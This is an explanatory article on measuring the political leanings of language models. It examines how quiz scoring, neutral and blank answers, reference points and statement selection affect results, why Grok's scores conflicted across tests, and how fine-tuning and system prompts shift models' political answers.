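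Frequent neutral replies therefore limit how far from the centre a model can score. Qwen 3.6 Max Preview chose "neutral" for 82% of items in Bućan and colleagues' test. On a quiz with this kind of scoring and equally weighted items, the remaining 18% could move its score from 50% to 59% at most, even if all those answers were strong and in the same direction. A model with the same opinions that chose "neutral" less often could score much further out. On the Political Compass, which has no neutral option, the model would have to agree or disagree with every item.

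Blank answers cause a different difficulty. In the reconstruction that Gurgurov and colleagues used, the formulas are:

economic score = (sum of economic points) / 8.0 + 0.38

social score = (sum of social points) / 19.5 + 2.41

If a blank adds nothing to the sum, an empty answer sheet scores (0.38, 2.41), which is mildly authoritarian. This score has no political meaning, because it depends on how points are divided between the answers and the constant. Adding a point to all four answers of an item and subtracting it from the constant doesn't change the score of any complete sheet, but does change the score of a sheet that leaves the item blank. Two reconstructions that agree on every complete sheet can therefore score an incomplete one differently.

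How a quiz scores blanks can matter in practice. In Gurgurov and colleagues' study, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model almost always gave a usable answer in English, but gave none for more than a quarter of the items in Russian. Giving each blank the average value of the item's four answers avoids the false authoritarian score, since a quiz with no answers then scores (0, 0). However, it also moves a model's score towards the centre each time the model declines to answer.

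## Whether different quizzes measure the same thing

Two quizzes can use the same name for an axis, such as "economic" or "authoritarian", but have questions about different things. A model could then get conflicting results even if it answered every item on both quizzes and both scoring rules worked as intended. One check is to give several quizzes to the same models and see whether the models rank in the same order on each one.

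### Correlations between axes

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 to 1. It is close to 1 if the models furthest to the left on one quiz are also the furthest to the left on another. A correlation near 0 means that a model's score on one quiz doesn't help predict its score on the other, and a correlation near -1 means that the models' order is reversed.

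Sakhawat and colleagues made a table of the correlations between every pair of axes they compared from their three quizzes. Psychologists call this a multitrait-multimethod table, because it crosses several traits (economics, authority and cultural progressivism) with several methods of measuring them (the quizzes). Tests of the same trait should correlate, which is called convergent validity. They should also correlate more strongly than tests of different traits, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls discriminant validity.

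The economic axes meet both conditions. The Political Compass correlates at 0.92 with 8Values and 0.91 with SapplyValues, and those two quizzes correlate at 0.92 with each other. None of the three economic axes correlates above 0.24 with cultural progressivism.

The results for the social axes are less consistent. Sakhawat and colleagues reversed some axes before calculating these figures so that related directions would have the same sign.

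| | 8Values authority to liberty | SapplyValues authority | 8Values progress | SapplyValues progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass social axis | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 8Values authority to liberty | | -0.19 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| SapplyValues authority | | | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 8Values progress | | | | 0.79 |

Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the Compass's social axis reflects models' cultural values rather than their views on authority, because it correlates at 0.72 with progressivism on SapplyValues and at only 0.03 with authority. This is plausible because 29 of the Compass's 62 statements come from the sections on personal values, religion and sex, including one that abortion should always be illegal when the woman's life is not in danger. Someone could reject such statements and still want a powerful state.

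However, the Compass's social axis correlates just as strongly (0.74) with the 8Values axis from authority to liberty. The SapplyValues authority axis correlates at no more than 0.16 with any other social axis, but at 0.40 to 0.55 with the three economic ones. The other four social axes all correlate with one another at 0.56 to 0.79, whether their names refer to authority or to culture. They seem to measure one broad social dimension, at least for these models.

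Sakhawat and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.82 between axes that are supposed to measure the same trait, but the seven such correlations in their table average only 0.59. The average is lower because the SapplyValues authority axis does not agree with either of the other two authority axes.

### Seven models or twenty-six

The paper also gives a correlation of -0.64 between the Compass's social axis and SapplyValues progressivism, and describes it as the same correlation as the 0.72, calculated before the researchers reversed any axes. The reversal explains the difference in sign, because libertarian scores are negative on the Compass and progressive scores are positive on SapplyValues, so the raw correlation is negative when the more libertarian models are also the more progressive ones. But reversing an axis doesn't change the size of a correlation, so -0.64 would become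 0.64, not 0.72.

The 0.72 and the -0.64 almost certainly come from different sets of models. Sakhawat and colleagues report p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce a correlation and depend on the number of observations. The p-values for the 0.72 and the economic correlations fit 70 sets of scores, the number from the rewording test, in which seven models took each quiz with ten opening lines. The -0.64 appears in a separate chart for the main group of 26 models, whose published averages give a correlation of about -0.66.

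The economic correlations depend much more on the choice of models. In the rewording test, Grok 4.1 Fast was so far to the right of the other six models on the Compass's economic axis that it alone accounts for 73% of the variance in the average scores. If the quizzes all place this model far to the right of the rest, their correlation will be high even if they rank the other six quite differently. The p-values also overstate the evidence, because ten runs of one model are not ten independent observations.

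The right-hand column below uses the published averages for the 26 models, except for the last figure, which is Sakhawat and colleagues' own.

| Pair of axes | Seven models, ten opening lines | 26 models |
|---|---|---|
| Compass and 8Values, economic | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Compass and SapplyValues, economic | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 8Values and SapplyValues, economic | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Compass social and 8Values liberty | 0.74 | 0.82 |
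| Compass social and SapplyValues progress | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Compass social and SapplyValues authority | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Even the 0.53 falls to 0.37 without Grok 4. Such low figures don't necessarily mean that the quizzes measure different things, because most of the 26 models score within a few points of one another, and small errors can easily change their order.

The quizzes agree much better about which side of the economic centre a model is on, since all three put nearly every model on the left. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* cites agreement between quizzes to justify relying on the Compass alone. That justification is therefore reasonable for questions about economic direction, but weaker for ranking similar models and weaker still for conclusions about state power.

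### One model on three quizzes

Sakhawat and colleagues' results for the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B show how much a single model's political placement can vary between quizzes. The quizzes also use different sign conventions, so the table lists what a high score means on each axis.

| Quiz and axis | A high score means | Centre | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
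| Compass, economic | Right | 0 | -0.49 | -4.24 |
| SapplyValues, economic | Right | 0 | +2.33 | -1.67 |
| 8Values, economic | Equality (left) | 50 | 50.6 | 66.0 |
| Compass, social | Authoritarian | 0 | -4.31 | -2.72 |
| SapplyValues, authority | Authoritarian | 0 | +0.67 | +1.33 |
| 8Values, government | Liberty | 50 | 56.6 | 51.2 |
| SapplyValues, culture | Progressive | 0 | -3.12 | +2.81 |
| 8Values, society | Progress | 50 | 57.8 | 57.9 |

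On economics, the base version is slightly left of centre on the Compass, right of centre on SapplyValues and almost exactly in the centre on 8Values. The chat version is on the economic left in all three quizzes, but it is libertarian on the Compass and mildly authoritarian on SapplyValues.

The quizzes also give different results for how much more progressive the chat training made the model. On SapplyValues, the model moved almost six points, from the conservative side to the progressive side. On 8Values, its score for social progress rose by only 0.1 on a 100-point scale.

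The base version's split is weak evidence because the model completed each quiz only once. Sakhawat and colleagues took its most probable answer to each item, so a few items with almost equally probable answers could have produced the split. The smaller base model, Llama 3 8B, has a different split. It is left of centre on the Compass and SapplyValues but on the free-market side of 8Values, at 41.0.

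The evidence for the chat version's split is much stronger, and the pattern is too regular for random variation between runs to explain. In the main experiment, the chat version wrote its answers and took each quiz ten times. It averaged -4.25 on the Compass's social axis and scored +1.00 on SapplyValues authority every time. Twenty of the 26 models showed the same split, scoring libertarian on the Compass and authoritarian on SapplyValues.

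### Where each quiz puts the centre

A high correlation does not guarantee that two quizzes put a model on the same side. Suppose four models score -4, -3, -2 and -1 on one quiz, where negative means left, and each scores 2.5 points higher on a second quiz, giving -1.5, -0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but the second quiz puts two of the four left-scoring models on the right.

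The correlation is nevertheless perfect. Its formula uses only each score's distance from the average on the same quiz:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are a model's scores on the two quizzes, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The averages are -2.5 and 0, so the differences from the average are -1.5, -0.5, +0.5 and +1.5 on both quizzes. The numerator and denominator are both 5, which gives r = 1. Adding 2.5 points to every score also raises the average by 2.5, so the differences and r stay the same.

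Grok 4 scored just left of centre on the Compass's economic axis but right of centre on SapplyValues, at +1.50. The two scores differ by less than two points on scales that are 20 points wide. The Nolan Test rated as moderate most models that other quizzes put on the left. This could also be because its centre is in a different place, though nobody has tested this.

What a quiz treats as the centre is its reference point, and the quizzes in common use have three kinds.

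| Reference point | Example | What the result means | What could change the result if the answers stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed zero | Political Compass | Distance from the point where left and right answers cancel out | New scoring weights |
| Groups in a population | Pew typology | The group of US adults with the most similar answers | A new survey with new groups |
| Party positions | Wahl-O-Mat | The share of points in common with each party | New parties, or parties that change their minds |

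*Navigating the digital spectrum* argues that there is no reason to treat the Compass's (0, 0) as the average position of the public, which differs from one society to another. The researchers also note that, as far as they know, nobody has substantially revised the statements or weights since 2001. Some questions that divided parties then may now have broad agreement, and newer disputes are missing. The researchers recommend reading the scores as relative positions within an old and unchanging framework.

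A quiz can score a model's answers against a fixed zero or against the views of a population. Suppose 80% of people in one country want a higher minimum wage, but only 40% do in another. A quiz with a fixed zero gives a model that supports the increase the same points towards the left wherever the user lives. Compared with the public, the model is in a large majority in the first country and to the left of most people in the second. Neither description is wrong, so a headline that says only "left-leaning" is ambiguous.

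Quizzes based on party positions have no zero point. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a user gets two points for each statement on which they and a party have the same position, one point if exactly one of them is neutral, and none if they disagree. With 38 statements, the maximum is 76. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* weights these points by the model's answer probabilities. If a party agrees with a statement and the model's probabilities are 70% for "agree", 20% for "neutral" and 10% for "disagree", the model gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.6 points. The researchers used both this quiz and the Compass to test whether their results held in a party system unlike that of the United States.

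Under this rule, a cautious model that answers "neutral" to every statement gets at least one point for each, so it matches every party at 50% or more. Its closest party is the one with the most neutral positions.

Comparing models with parties avoids relying on a quiz writer's opinion of which answers are left-wing. Someone still has to decide which parties are on the left, but political scientists have studied that question for decades. However, a model close to the centre-left in Germany may have no obvious equivalent in the United States.

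### How the choice of questions changes the verdict

Even with the same reference point, two quizzes can give a model different results because they ask about different policies. This could not happen if the model took the same side on every policy. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models do this. It tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, on English translations of 239 statements from voting advice applications in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland.

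Before looking at a model's politics, the researchers discarded the statements on which it was unreliable. They wrote three paraphrases of each statement, a version with "not" added and a version with the opposite meaning. They also reversed the order of the answer labels and used six instructions. They drew 30 replies to every prompt and required a clear majority for one side. A model's answer counted only if it stayed the same for the paraphrases and the reversed labels and switched for the negated and opposite versions, so a model that agreed with everything would fail.

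The researchers then sorted the statements into policy areas, following a scheme from the Swiss voting advice application Smartvote. The medium and large models did not take one side throughout:

| Policy area | Position of the medium and large models |
|---|---|
| Welfare state | Clearly in favour of expanding it |
| Liberal society | Clearly in favour |
| Environmental protection | In favour, some only moderately |
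| Liberal economic policy | Moderately in favour |
| Law and order | In favour, except for one model with too few reliable answers |
| Restrictive migration policy | No clear position |

Support for the welfare state and the environment is typical of left-wing parties, while support for law and order and, to a lesser degree, a liberal economy is more typical of the right. Overall, the models' answers still matched left-leaning parties best. Ceron and colleagues therefore distinguish a political bias, a steady preference on a particular policy, from a political worldview, which is also consistent across policies. They found biases in the larger models but no consistent worldview.

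This standard is demanding, since many voters want both generous welfare and strict policing, and few people would call them incoherent. The models are also several generations old, and the researchers tested them without a neutral option. For comparing quizzes, though, the mix of left-wing and right-wing answers matters more than whether it counts as incoherent. Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer to every welfare item and the right-wing answer to every law-and-order item, and each answer counts for one point. It would score six points to the left on a quiz with eight welfare items and two law-and-order items, and six points to the right if those numbers were swapped, even though its opinions stayed the same.

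Answers may also depend on how abstract the questions are. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) finds that models which agree with centre-left parties on Smartvote give more centrist answers to Swiss referendum questions.

### What changing the statements does to people's results

Political scientists found the same problem in quizzes for people long before anyone gave such quizzes to chatbots. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) examines a Belgian voting advice application called Doe De Stemtest. Its makers wrote 50 statements, balanced across issues and between left and right, and used 36 of them in the 2007 edition. A random sample of 1,000 Flemish citizens had answered all 50.

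There are about 937 billion ways to choose 36 statements from 50. The researchers drew 500,000 of these sets at random, and for each one they calculated which party each citizen was closest to. The citizens' answers and the parties' positions never changed, so any difference in the results came from the choice of statements.

| Party or alliance | Average share of advice | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest share |
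|---|---|---|---|
| CD&V-N-VA (mainly Christian democrats) | 16.0% | 4.1 points | 5% and 32% |
| Vlaams Belang (far right) | 12.5% | 3.6 points | 4% and 26% |
| VLD-Vivant (mainly liberals) | 6.8% | 3.9 points | 0.3% and 23% |

The extremes are rare, and the lowest and highest of half a million results will always be far apart, so the standard deviation is a better guide to a typical quiz. For CD&V-N-VA, about two thirds of the sets gave a share between 12% and 20%, which is still a large difference for a quiz that hundreds of thousands of voters use for advice.

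The simulation probably understates how much two separate quizzes can differ, because its sets of 36 statements all come from one list of 50 that the same experts had already balanced. Any two sets share at least 22 statements, and about 26 on average. The Political Compass and the Pew typology do not draw on a common list.

When Walgrave and colleagues gave more weight to the issues each party emphasised in its manifesto, the results varied even more. The average standard deviation for the five main parties rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points, because adding or removing a heavily weighted statement has a larger effect.

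They also cite a comparison of two real quizzes from the 2006 Dutch election, Stemwijzer and Kieskompas, in which only 43% of people who used both got the same advice. Stemwijzer recommended the Socialist Party to 28% of its users in the sample, and Kieskompas to 12%. The two quizzes also match users with parties in different ways, so these differences can't all come from the statements. Requiring the same top party from a long list is also a strict test, which two quizzes could fail while recommending similar parties.

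The choice of statements affects a quiz's results in partly predictable ways. *A perfect match?* (2014), a later study of the same Belgian application, found that including more statements about classic left-right issues matched a larger number of left-wing voters with left-wing parties and right-wing voters with right-wing parties. Including more of these statements also favoured parties with more extreme positions on those issues. Similarly, a quiz that concentrates on tax and welfare could make a model with left-wing economic views look more partisan than one that covers many topics. However, these studies used people's answers, so they do not show how large the effect would be for a model.

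### The Political Compass and an academic survey

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared the Compass with questions from the World Values Survey. Unlike the Compass, the survey has published documentation of how researchers developed and tested its questions. The team combined 27 political items from the survey with the Compass's 62 and tested 11 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon. Four of the 11 were base models.

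GPT-4 rewrote each statement twice, once with the same meaning and once to express the opposite political side. The researchers gave the models all three versions, each with nine different introductions and once with none. The models answered each prompt three times, producing 88,110 replies in total. Nearly all the prompts allowed free-form answers. A classifier labelled each reply as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated, and the researchers dropped about a third of the replies because the classifier's confidence was too low.

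They scored both sets of questions in the same way, which removes the scoring rule as a reason for any disagreement. For left-wing statements, they took the share of replies that agreed minus the share that disagreed, and did the same for right-wing statements. The final score is:

bias = (right-wing result − left-wing result) / 2

The bias score runs from -1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, for a net agreement of 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its net agreement with those is -0.2, and its bias is (-0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = -0.3. A model that agrees with everything has a net agreement of 1 on both sides and a bias of zero, so acquiescence can't produce a lean on this measure.

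The reversals were less exact than this arithmetic suggests. One survey item calls it good to have a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. The reversed version calls it crucial to have a democratic leader who works cohesively with parliament and is accountable to the people. Someone could reject the original and still find "crucial" or "cohesively" too strong.

No model was clearly on the right with either set of questions. The chat models were further left than the base models, which were close to zero, but GPT-4 was near the centre and even the most biased models were well short of the extreme. The ranking of the models was less consistent between the two sets. Faulborn and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order by both sets minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It was 0.71 for economic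 questions and 0.60 for cultural ones.

Eleven models make 55 pairs. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.71 means that the two instruments ranked eight of those pairs in opposite orders on economics, and a tau of 0.60 means that they did so for 11 pairs on culture. Some of these reversals are probably noise, since the four base models had similar scores with wide margins of error. Others are harder to attribute to noise. The two instruments gave significantly different overall scores for four models, including GPT-3.5, which scored further left on the Compass.

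Faulborn and colleagues conclude that the Compass exaggerates the bias of some models. This assumes that the World Values Survey is more accurate. The survey is better documented, which is a good reason to trust its individual questions, but two of the researchers decided which answers counted as left or right, and a different selection of survey questions could have given another result. The experiment is better evidence that the choice of questions affects a model's score than that either set measures its position correctly.

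GPT-3.5's answers about welfare show how this can happen. It agreed with the Compass's statement that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support, and with the survey's statement that government should take more responsibility for making sure everyone is provided for. Faulborn and colleagues describe these as opposite responses caused by the way the statements frame the issue. The first is scored as right-wing and the second as left-wing, but a person could sincerely hold both views by making an exception for those who refuse work. The pair does not explain why the Compass as a whole put GPT-3.5 further left, because this Compass item moves the model to the right.

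## Why Grok moved right on one quiz and scored left on another

In 2025, Brookings gave the Political Compass Test and Pew's 16-question typology quiz to seven chatbots to find out whether the chatbots had changed with the politics of Washington. Five were mainstream products: ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok. The other two, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search, came from conservative social media companies.

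The researchers kept the most frequent of three answers to each question, or the median if all three differed. When a chatbot refused, they repeated the instruction to choose an answer. They then compared the results with those from Rozado's 2024 study.

| Chatbot | Political Compass | Pew typology |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Further right than in earlier testing | Establishment Liberal |
| Arya | The most conservative of the chatbots on both axes | Faith and Flag Conservative, the group furthest to the right |
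| Truth Search | Liberal on both axes | Outsider Left |

Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had clearly moved. The others still leaned left when they answered.

Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question, but its answers differed between the three runs on 34 of the 80 questions (42.5%). It also sometimes garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Both quizzes still placed it on the right, so inconsistent answers are not enough to make two quizzes disagree, at least when most of the answers stay on one side.

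Truth Social's chatbot, Truth Search, by contrast, runs on Perplexity, a search engine that writes its answers with AI. It cited only a handful of conservative outlets, many of them irrelevant to the question, but it still gave liberal answers on both quizzes. Truth Social seems to have changed the chatbot's sources without changing the political lean of its answers.

Two models gave few answers to compare. Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which had regularly picked an option and added context. When Sonnet 4.5 did choose, it sometimes wrote that the choice was arbitrary and made only because the researchers insisted.

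Nearly all the chatbots also avoided Pew's request to rate the two main US parties from 0 to 100, either by giving both parties 50 or by not answering. Arya gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70.

### A move to the right or a place on the right

The Compass result in the Brookings article shows how Grok changed since an earlier test, while the Pew result shows its position at one time. A model can move a long way to the right and still be left of centre, and the article gives no coordinates to show that Grok crossed the centre.

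The first Grok scored left of centre in Rozado's tests from the winter of 2023 to 2024, as did most of the other chatbots, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*. The average for all 24 models on the economic axis was -3.69. A model that started there and moved three points to the right would still be left of centre, at about -0.7.

Sakhawat and colleagues' results from late 2025 suggest that something like this happened. Grok 4 averaged -0.44 on the economic axis in their test, well to the right of most models but just left of zero. If the Grok in the Brookings test scored about the same, both quizzes placed it left of centre and differed only in how far. However, Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.03 in the same study, so this explanation depends heavily on which version Brookings tested.

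The Pew quiz also detects movement poorly because it only assigns respondents to a group, and the result changes only when their answers become closer to another group's typical answers. The Compass gives scores to two decimal places, so a single changed answer is visible. Grok could have moved right on both quizzes, with only the Compass showing it.

### Issues, reference points, weights and noise

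If Grok did score right of centre on the Compass, several features of the quizzes could explain the disagreement without any inconsistency in Grok.

One reason is the mix of issues in each quiz. The Compass scores economics on its own axis, so a change in economic answers shows up there regardless of the other answers. Pew's quiz combines economic, social and other answers into one placement, so liberal answers on other topics can outweigh a few free-market ones. Grok also differs from other models more on some issues than on others. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 policy propositions before the Swedish election. It found that Grok's positions had the lowest average correlation with the others', at 0.627, and differed mainly on migration, crime and gender. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored -0.46 (against), while the other five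 averaged +0.83 (in favour). All the models tended to favour deporting immigrants immediately for minor offences, but Grok's support was stronger, at +1.43 compared with an average of +0.63. A quiz with many questions on those subjects would show a much larger gap between Grok and the other models than one without them.

The Compass also measures from a fixed zero, while Pew compares respondents with groups of US adults. In Pew's party ratings, a score of 50 for both parties, which people rarely give, fits neither the strongly Democratic groups nor the strongly Republican ones. If Grok gave the same neutral ratings as most of the chatbots, its policy answers largely decided its group.

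No single item's weight dominates the Compass's economic axis, but switching about four answers from one extreme to the other is enough to shift the score by four points. Four new opinions on taxes and business could therefore move the model's score noticeably while leaving almost everything else about the model unchanged.

Noise could also have contributed. If Grok agrees with a statement 70% of the time, the most frequent of three answers will be "disagree" about 22% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). Across a whole quiz, though, such errors partly cancel out. In Sakhawat and colleagues' test, the least consistent of the 26 models had a standard deviation of 0.89 points on the economic axis. For a model that inconsistent, the difference between one completed quiz and an earlier average of ten would have a standard deviation of about 0.93 points, so noise alone would be unlikely to produce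 a shift of two points or more.

That estimate may not hold for every version of Grok. Three answers per question are too few to show whether a model alternates between free-market and left-wing runs, as Grok 4.5 did in Unslop.run's test.

The Brookings test also differed from Rozado's study in procedure, not just in date. Rozado used many different opening and closing lines and averaged ten quizzes, while Brookings used one pair of lines and a single completed quiz. Since phrasing alone moved some older models by about three points, the change in procedure could explain part of Grok's shift. This is less likely because the other mainstream chatbots did not shift similarly under the same change, although phrasing does not affect all models equally.

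### Changed instructions between versions of Grok

Brookings considers fine-tuning the most likely cause of Grok's shift. It cites a July 2025 exchange in which Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it. A new version the next day named low birth rates instead.

The speed of that change is also consistent with an edit to the system prompt, which takes minutes and doesn't alter the trained model. Users were already complaining of a rightward tilt that month, and Fortune (2025) linked it to new instructions for Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased.

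In a more systematic test, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its developer interface, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The reporters recreated older versions of Grok by supplying the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, so the comparison is mainly evidence about how those prompts affected its answers.

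By July 11, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions compared with the May version, particularly on government and the economy. The newspaper, quoted by the statistics blog FlowingData (2025), also reported that answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder's summary makes the weaker claim that Grok "still" leans left on those issues.

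Grok's answers moved right on at least 21 of the 41 questions and left on about 14. A quiz could therefore show a shift in either direction, depending on which kind of question made up most of it. This is the best evidence that one set of changes to Grok could move its results on two quizzes in different directions. It does not show that this happened in the Brookings test, because the Times used different questions and xAI changed Grok's instructions again on July 15.

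Even on social issues, Grok's answers did not all move in the same direction. On July 8, Grok answered that the number of genders was potentially infinite. Three days later, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two, although most of its social answers had moved the opposite way.

The Decoder also describes a business version, called Unprompted Grok, that runs without these instructions. It gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Brookings used Grok's paid chat product, so any instructions xAI had in place could have affected its result. Researchers who use Grok through the developer interface may get noticeably different answers.

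Other tests from the period gave conflicting results for Grok. According to freesystems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans who read answers from the major models released by late summer 2025 judged Grok the most left-wing. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that puts Grok in the left-leaning majority and another that found it the only right-leaning model among eight. Some of this disagreement must come from differences between versions, but tests of individual newer versions also give mixed results.

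In the Washington Post's June 2026 test, 40% of Grok 4.3's short answers contained only left-leaning arguments, 33% only right-leaning ones and 27% both, according to Business Today (2026). The Decoder reports that its position on transgender rights was exclusively right-leaning. An average over all the questions would put Grok slightly left of centre and hide its one-sided answers in both directions.

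Arya's results changed far more. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that, in the same test, Arya made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model since the Brookings test. The Post also used the developer interface with its own system prompt, so if Arya's conservatism depends partly on instructions in Gab's chat product, the Post's test would have missed their effect. Nobody has tested that explanation, but Arya's results show that a third test can give a different result even when two quizzes agree.

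Timoneda used the same scripted conversations about abortion to compare two releases of Grok, again scoring them from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| Scripted user | Grok 3, February 2026 | Grok 4.3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 on average; took a position in 23% of replies | 4.4 on average; took a position in 29% |
| Moderately liberal | 5.05 on average; took a position in 29% | 5.05 on average; took a position in 15% |

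The newer release was almost five points less permissive for strongly liberal users, but its average did not change for moderately liberal users. Each average comes from only 22 to 44 replies, some of them from the same conversation. Still, the gap for strongly liberal users is large, and an audit with only moderately liberal users would not have shown it.

The test procedure can also determine whether Grok expresses a preference at all. In Convovo's test of the US midterm races, Grok 4.7 mostly picked Republicans. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) describes a second version with web search turned off and the candidates' names and parties in the prompt. In 441 of that version's 479 races, Grok refused all three times it was asked, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 43. Because the search setting and the prompt both changed, the second version does not show which of them caused the refusals.

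### How far political training spreads

Retraining could produce Grok's split result if it changed some answers but not others. Experiments on other models suggest that training on one political topic usually changes answers on other topics too, though unevenly.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers. One set had 200 economics questions with answers favouring free markets. Others paired the same questions with left-leaning or balanced answers, or rewrote the answers in a chatbot's friendly tone. Another had 100 music questions with answers favouring country music, which the researchers chose as a marker of conservative American culture. None of the economics answers mentioned parties or politicians, and the music answers didn't discuss policy.

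The researchers then gave the models three questionnaires written by people: the Political Compass, the Wahl-O-Mat and 1,506 questions from Pew's surveys. For the Pew questions, they measured how closely a model's answers resembled those of Democrats and subtracted the same figure for Republicans, so a positive number in the fourth column below means the model's answers were closer to those of Democrats.

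| Training data | Compass, economic | Compass, social | Pew surveys | Closest German party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | -8.38 | -8.10 | +0.047 | Greens |
| Right-leaning economics, academic tone | -4.00 | -6.62 | +0.008 | Greens |
| Right-leaning economics, chatbot tone | +1.38 | -5.95 | -0.002 | FDP (free-market liberals) |
| Balanced economics, academic tone | -3.50 | -5.74 | +0.034 | Greens |
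| Left-leaning economics, academic tone | -10.00 | -9.49 | +0.072 | Die Linke (left) |
| Country music | +3.38 | +6.10 | -0.058 | AfD (far right) |

The model trained on right-leaning economics in an academic tone shows how a result like Grok's can arise. It moved 4.4 points to the right on the Compass. On the German Wahl-O-Mat quiz, its agreement with the Greens fell from 86% to 75% and its agreement with the FDP rose from 49% to 63%, but the Greens were still its closest match. A headline could therefore present the two results as conflicting, even though both quizzes registered the change.

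The spread can be uneven. The chatbot-tone version moved almost ten points on the economic axis but only about two on the social axis, where it remained strongly libertarian. Training on country music moved the model by more than ten points on both axes, so the spread can occur even when the training data doesn't discuss policy.

The balanced version is harder to interpret. On the Compass, it scored slightly further right than the model trained on right-leaning answers in the same tone, but on the survey questions it scored to the left of that model. The researchers suggest that even balanced economics has right-wing implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. Other work has found that training on film reviews or mathematics can also move Compass scores, so some of the shift may have little to do with the politics of the data.

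The same study compared training with prompting, either of which could have changed Grok. Instead of training the model, the researchers put five of the question-and-answer pairs in its system prompt. A language model then rated free-text answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). On new economics questions, right-leaning examples in the prompt moved the answers 0.21 to the right, nearly as far as training did (0.26). On most other subjects, the examples in the prompt had little effect, and in three categories they moved the answers slightly to the left. Training moved them to the right by an average of 0.19.

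This resembles the Times result, in which new instructions moved Grok to the right on economics and government but not on most social questions. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the Times tested Grok rather than GPT-4.1, and an instruction to be "politically incorrect" differs from five worked examples. Left-leaning examples in the prompt did affect answers on other subjects, so the effects of prompts are not always narrow.

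Training can also have narrow effects. When the researchers mixed the right-leaning economics data with an equal amount of ordinary questions about programming and everyday tasks, the model still shifted significantly in only two of ten other subject areas. With the left-leaning data, it still shifted in all ten, at about half the strength. The effects were also smaller on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. A company that retrained a left-leaning model with a few right-wing answers among much other material could therefore change the model's answers on economics without changing much else.

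In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for the cause of the spread. They fine-tuned left-wing and right-wing versions of four small Llama and Qwen models on each of six topics: crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. They then compared the activity of individual neurons, the network's computing units, between the two versions. They classed neurons that differed strongly for all six topics as general political neurons, which made up about 4.35% of the total. Another 0.65% or so were specific to particular topics.

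To test whether these neurons affect the answers, the researchers copied the neurons' activity from a right-wing version of the model into the original as it wrote its answers. Copying the general neurons' activity moved the answers to the right on all the topics. Copying the topic-specific neurons' activity mainly moved the answers on that topic. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the chosen neurons.

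Zhang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with the general neurons frozen, so that training could not alter them. They report that this reduced the spread to other topics by about 20%. For the larger Llama model, their measure of the spread fell from an average of 0.63 to 0.42 across the six training topics. The drop of 0.21 points matches their percentage, but it is a third of the original spread. Much of the spread therefore remained, and the reduction ranged from about half for training on crime to 8% for training on science. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not help. The program that labelled the answers could choose only "left" or "right", so the experiment could not detect a move towards neutrality.

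### Which explanations the answers can separate

Brookings published the chatbots' individual answers online, and answers like these can be used to test some of the explanations. Scoring each of the three runs separately would show how much of Grok's result is noise. Changing one Pew answer at a time would show whether a single answer determined the group Grok was assigned to. Comparing Grok's Compass answers with the older version's would show whether the shift came from a few economic questions or from small changes throughout the quiz.

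The effects of issues and reference points are harder to separate, because the two quizzes differ in both. To keep the issues constant, researchers would have to score the same answers against two reference points. For example, they could ask a sample of US adults the Compass statements, then compare Grok's answers with theirs and with the fixed zero.

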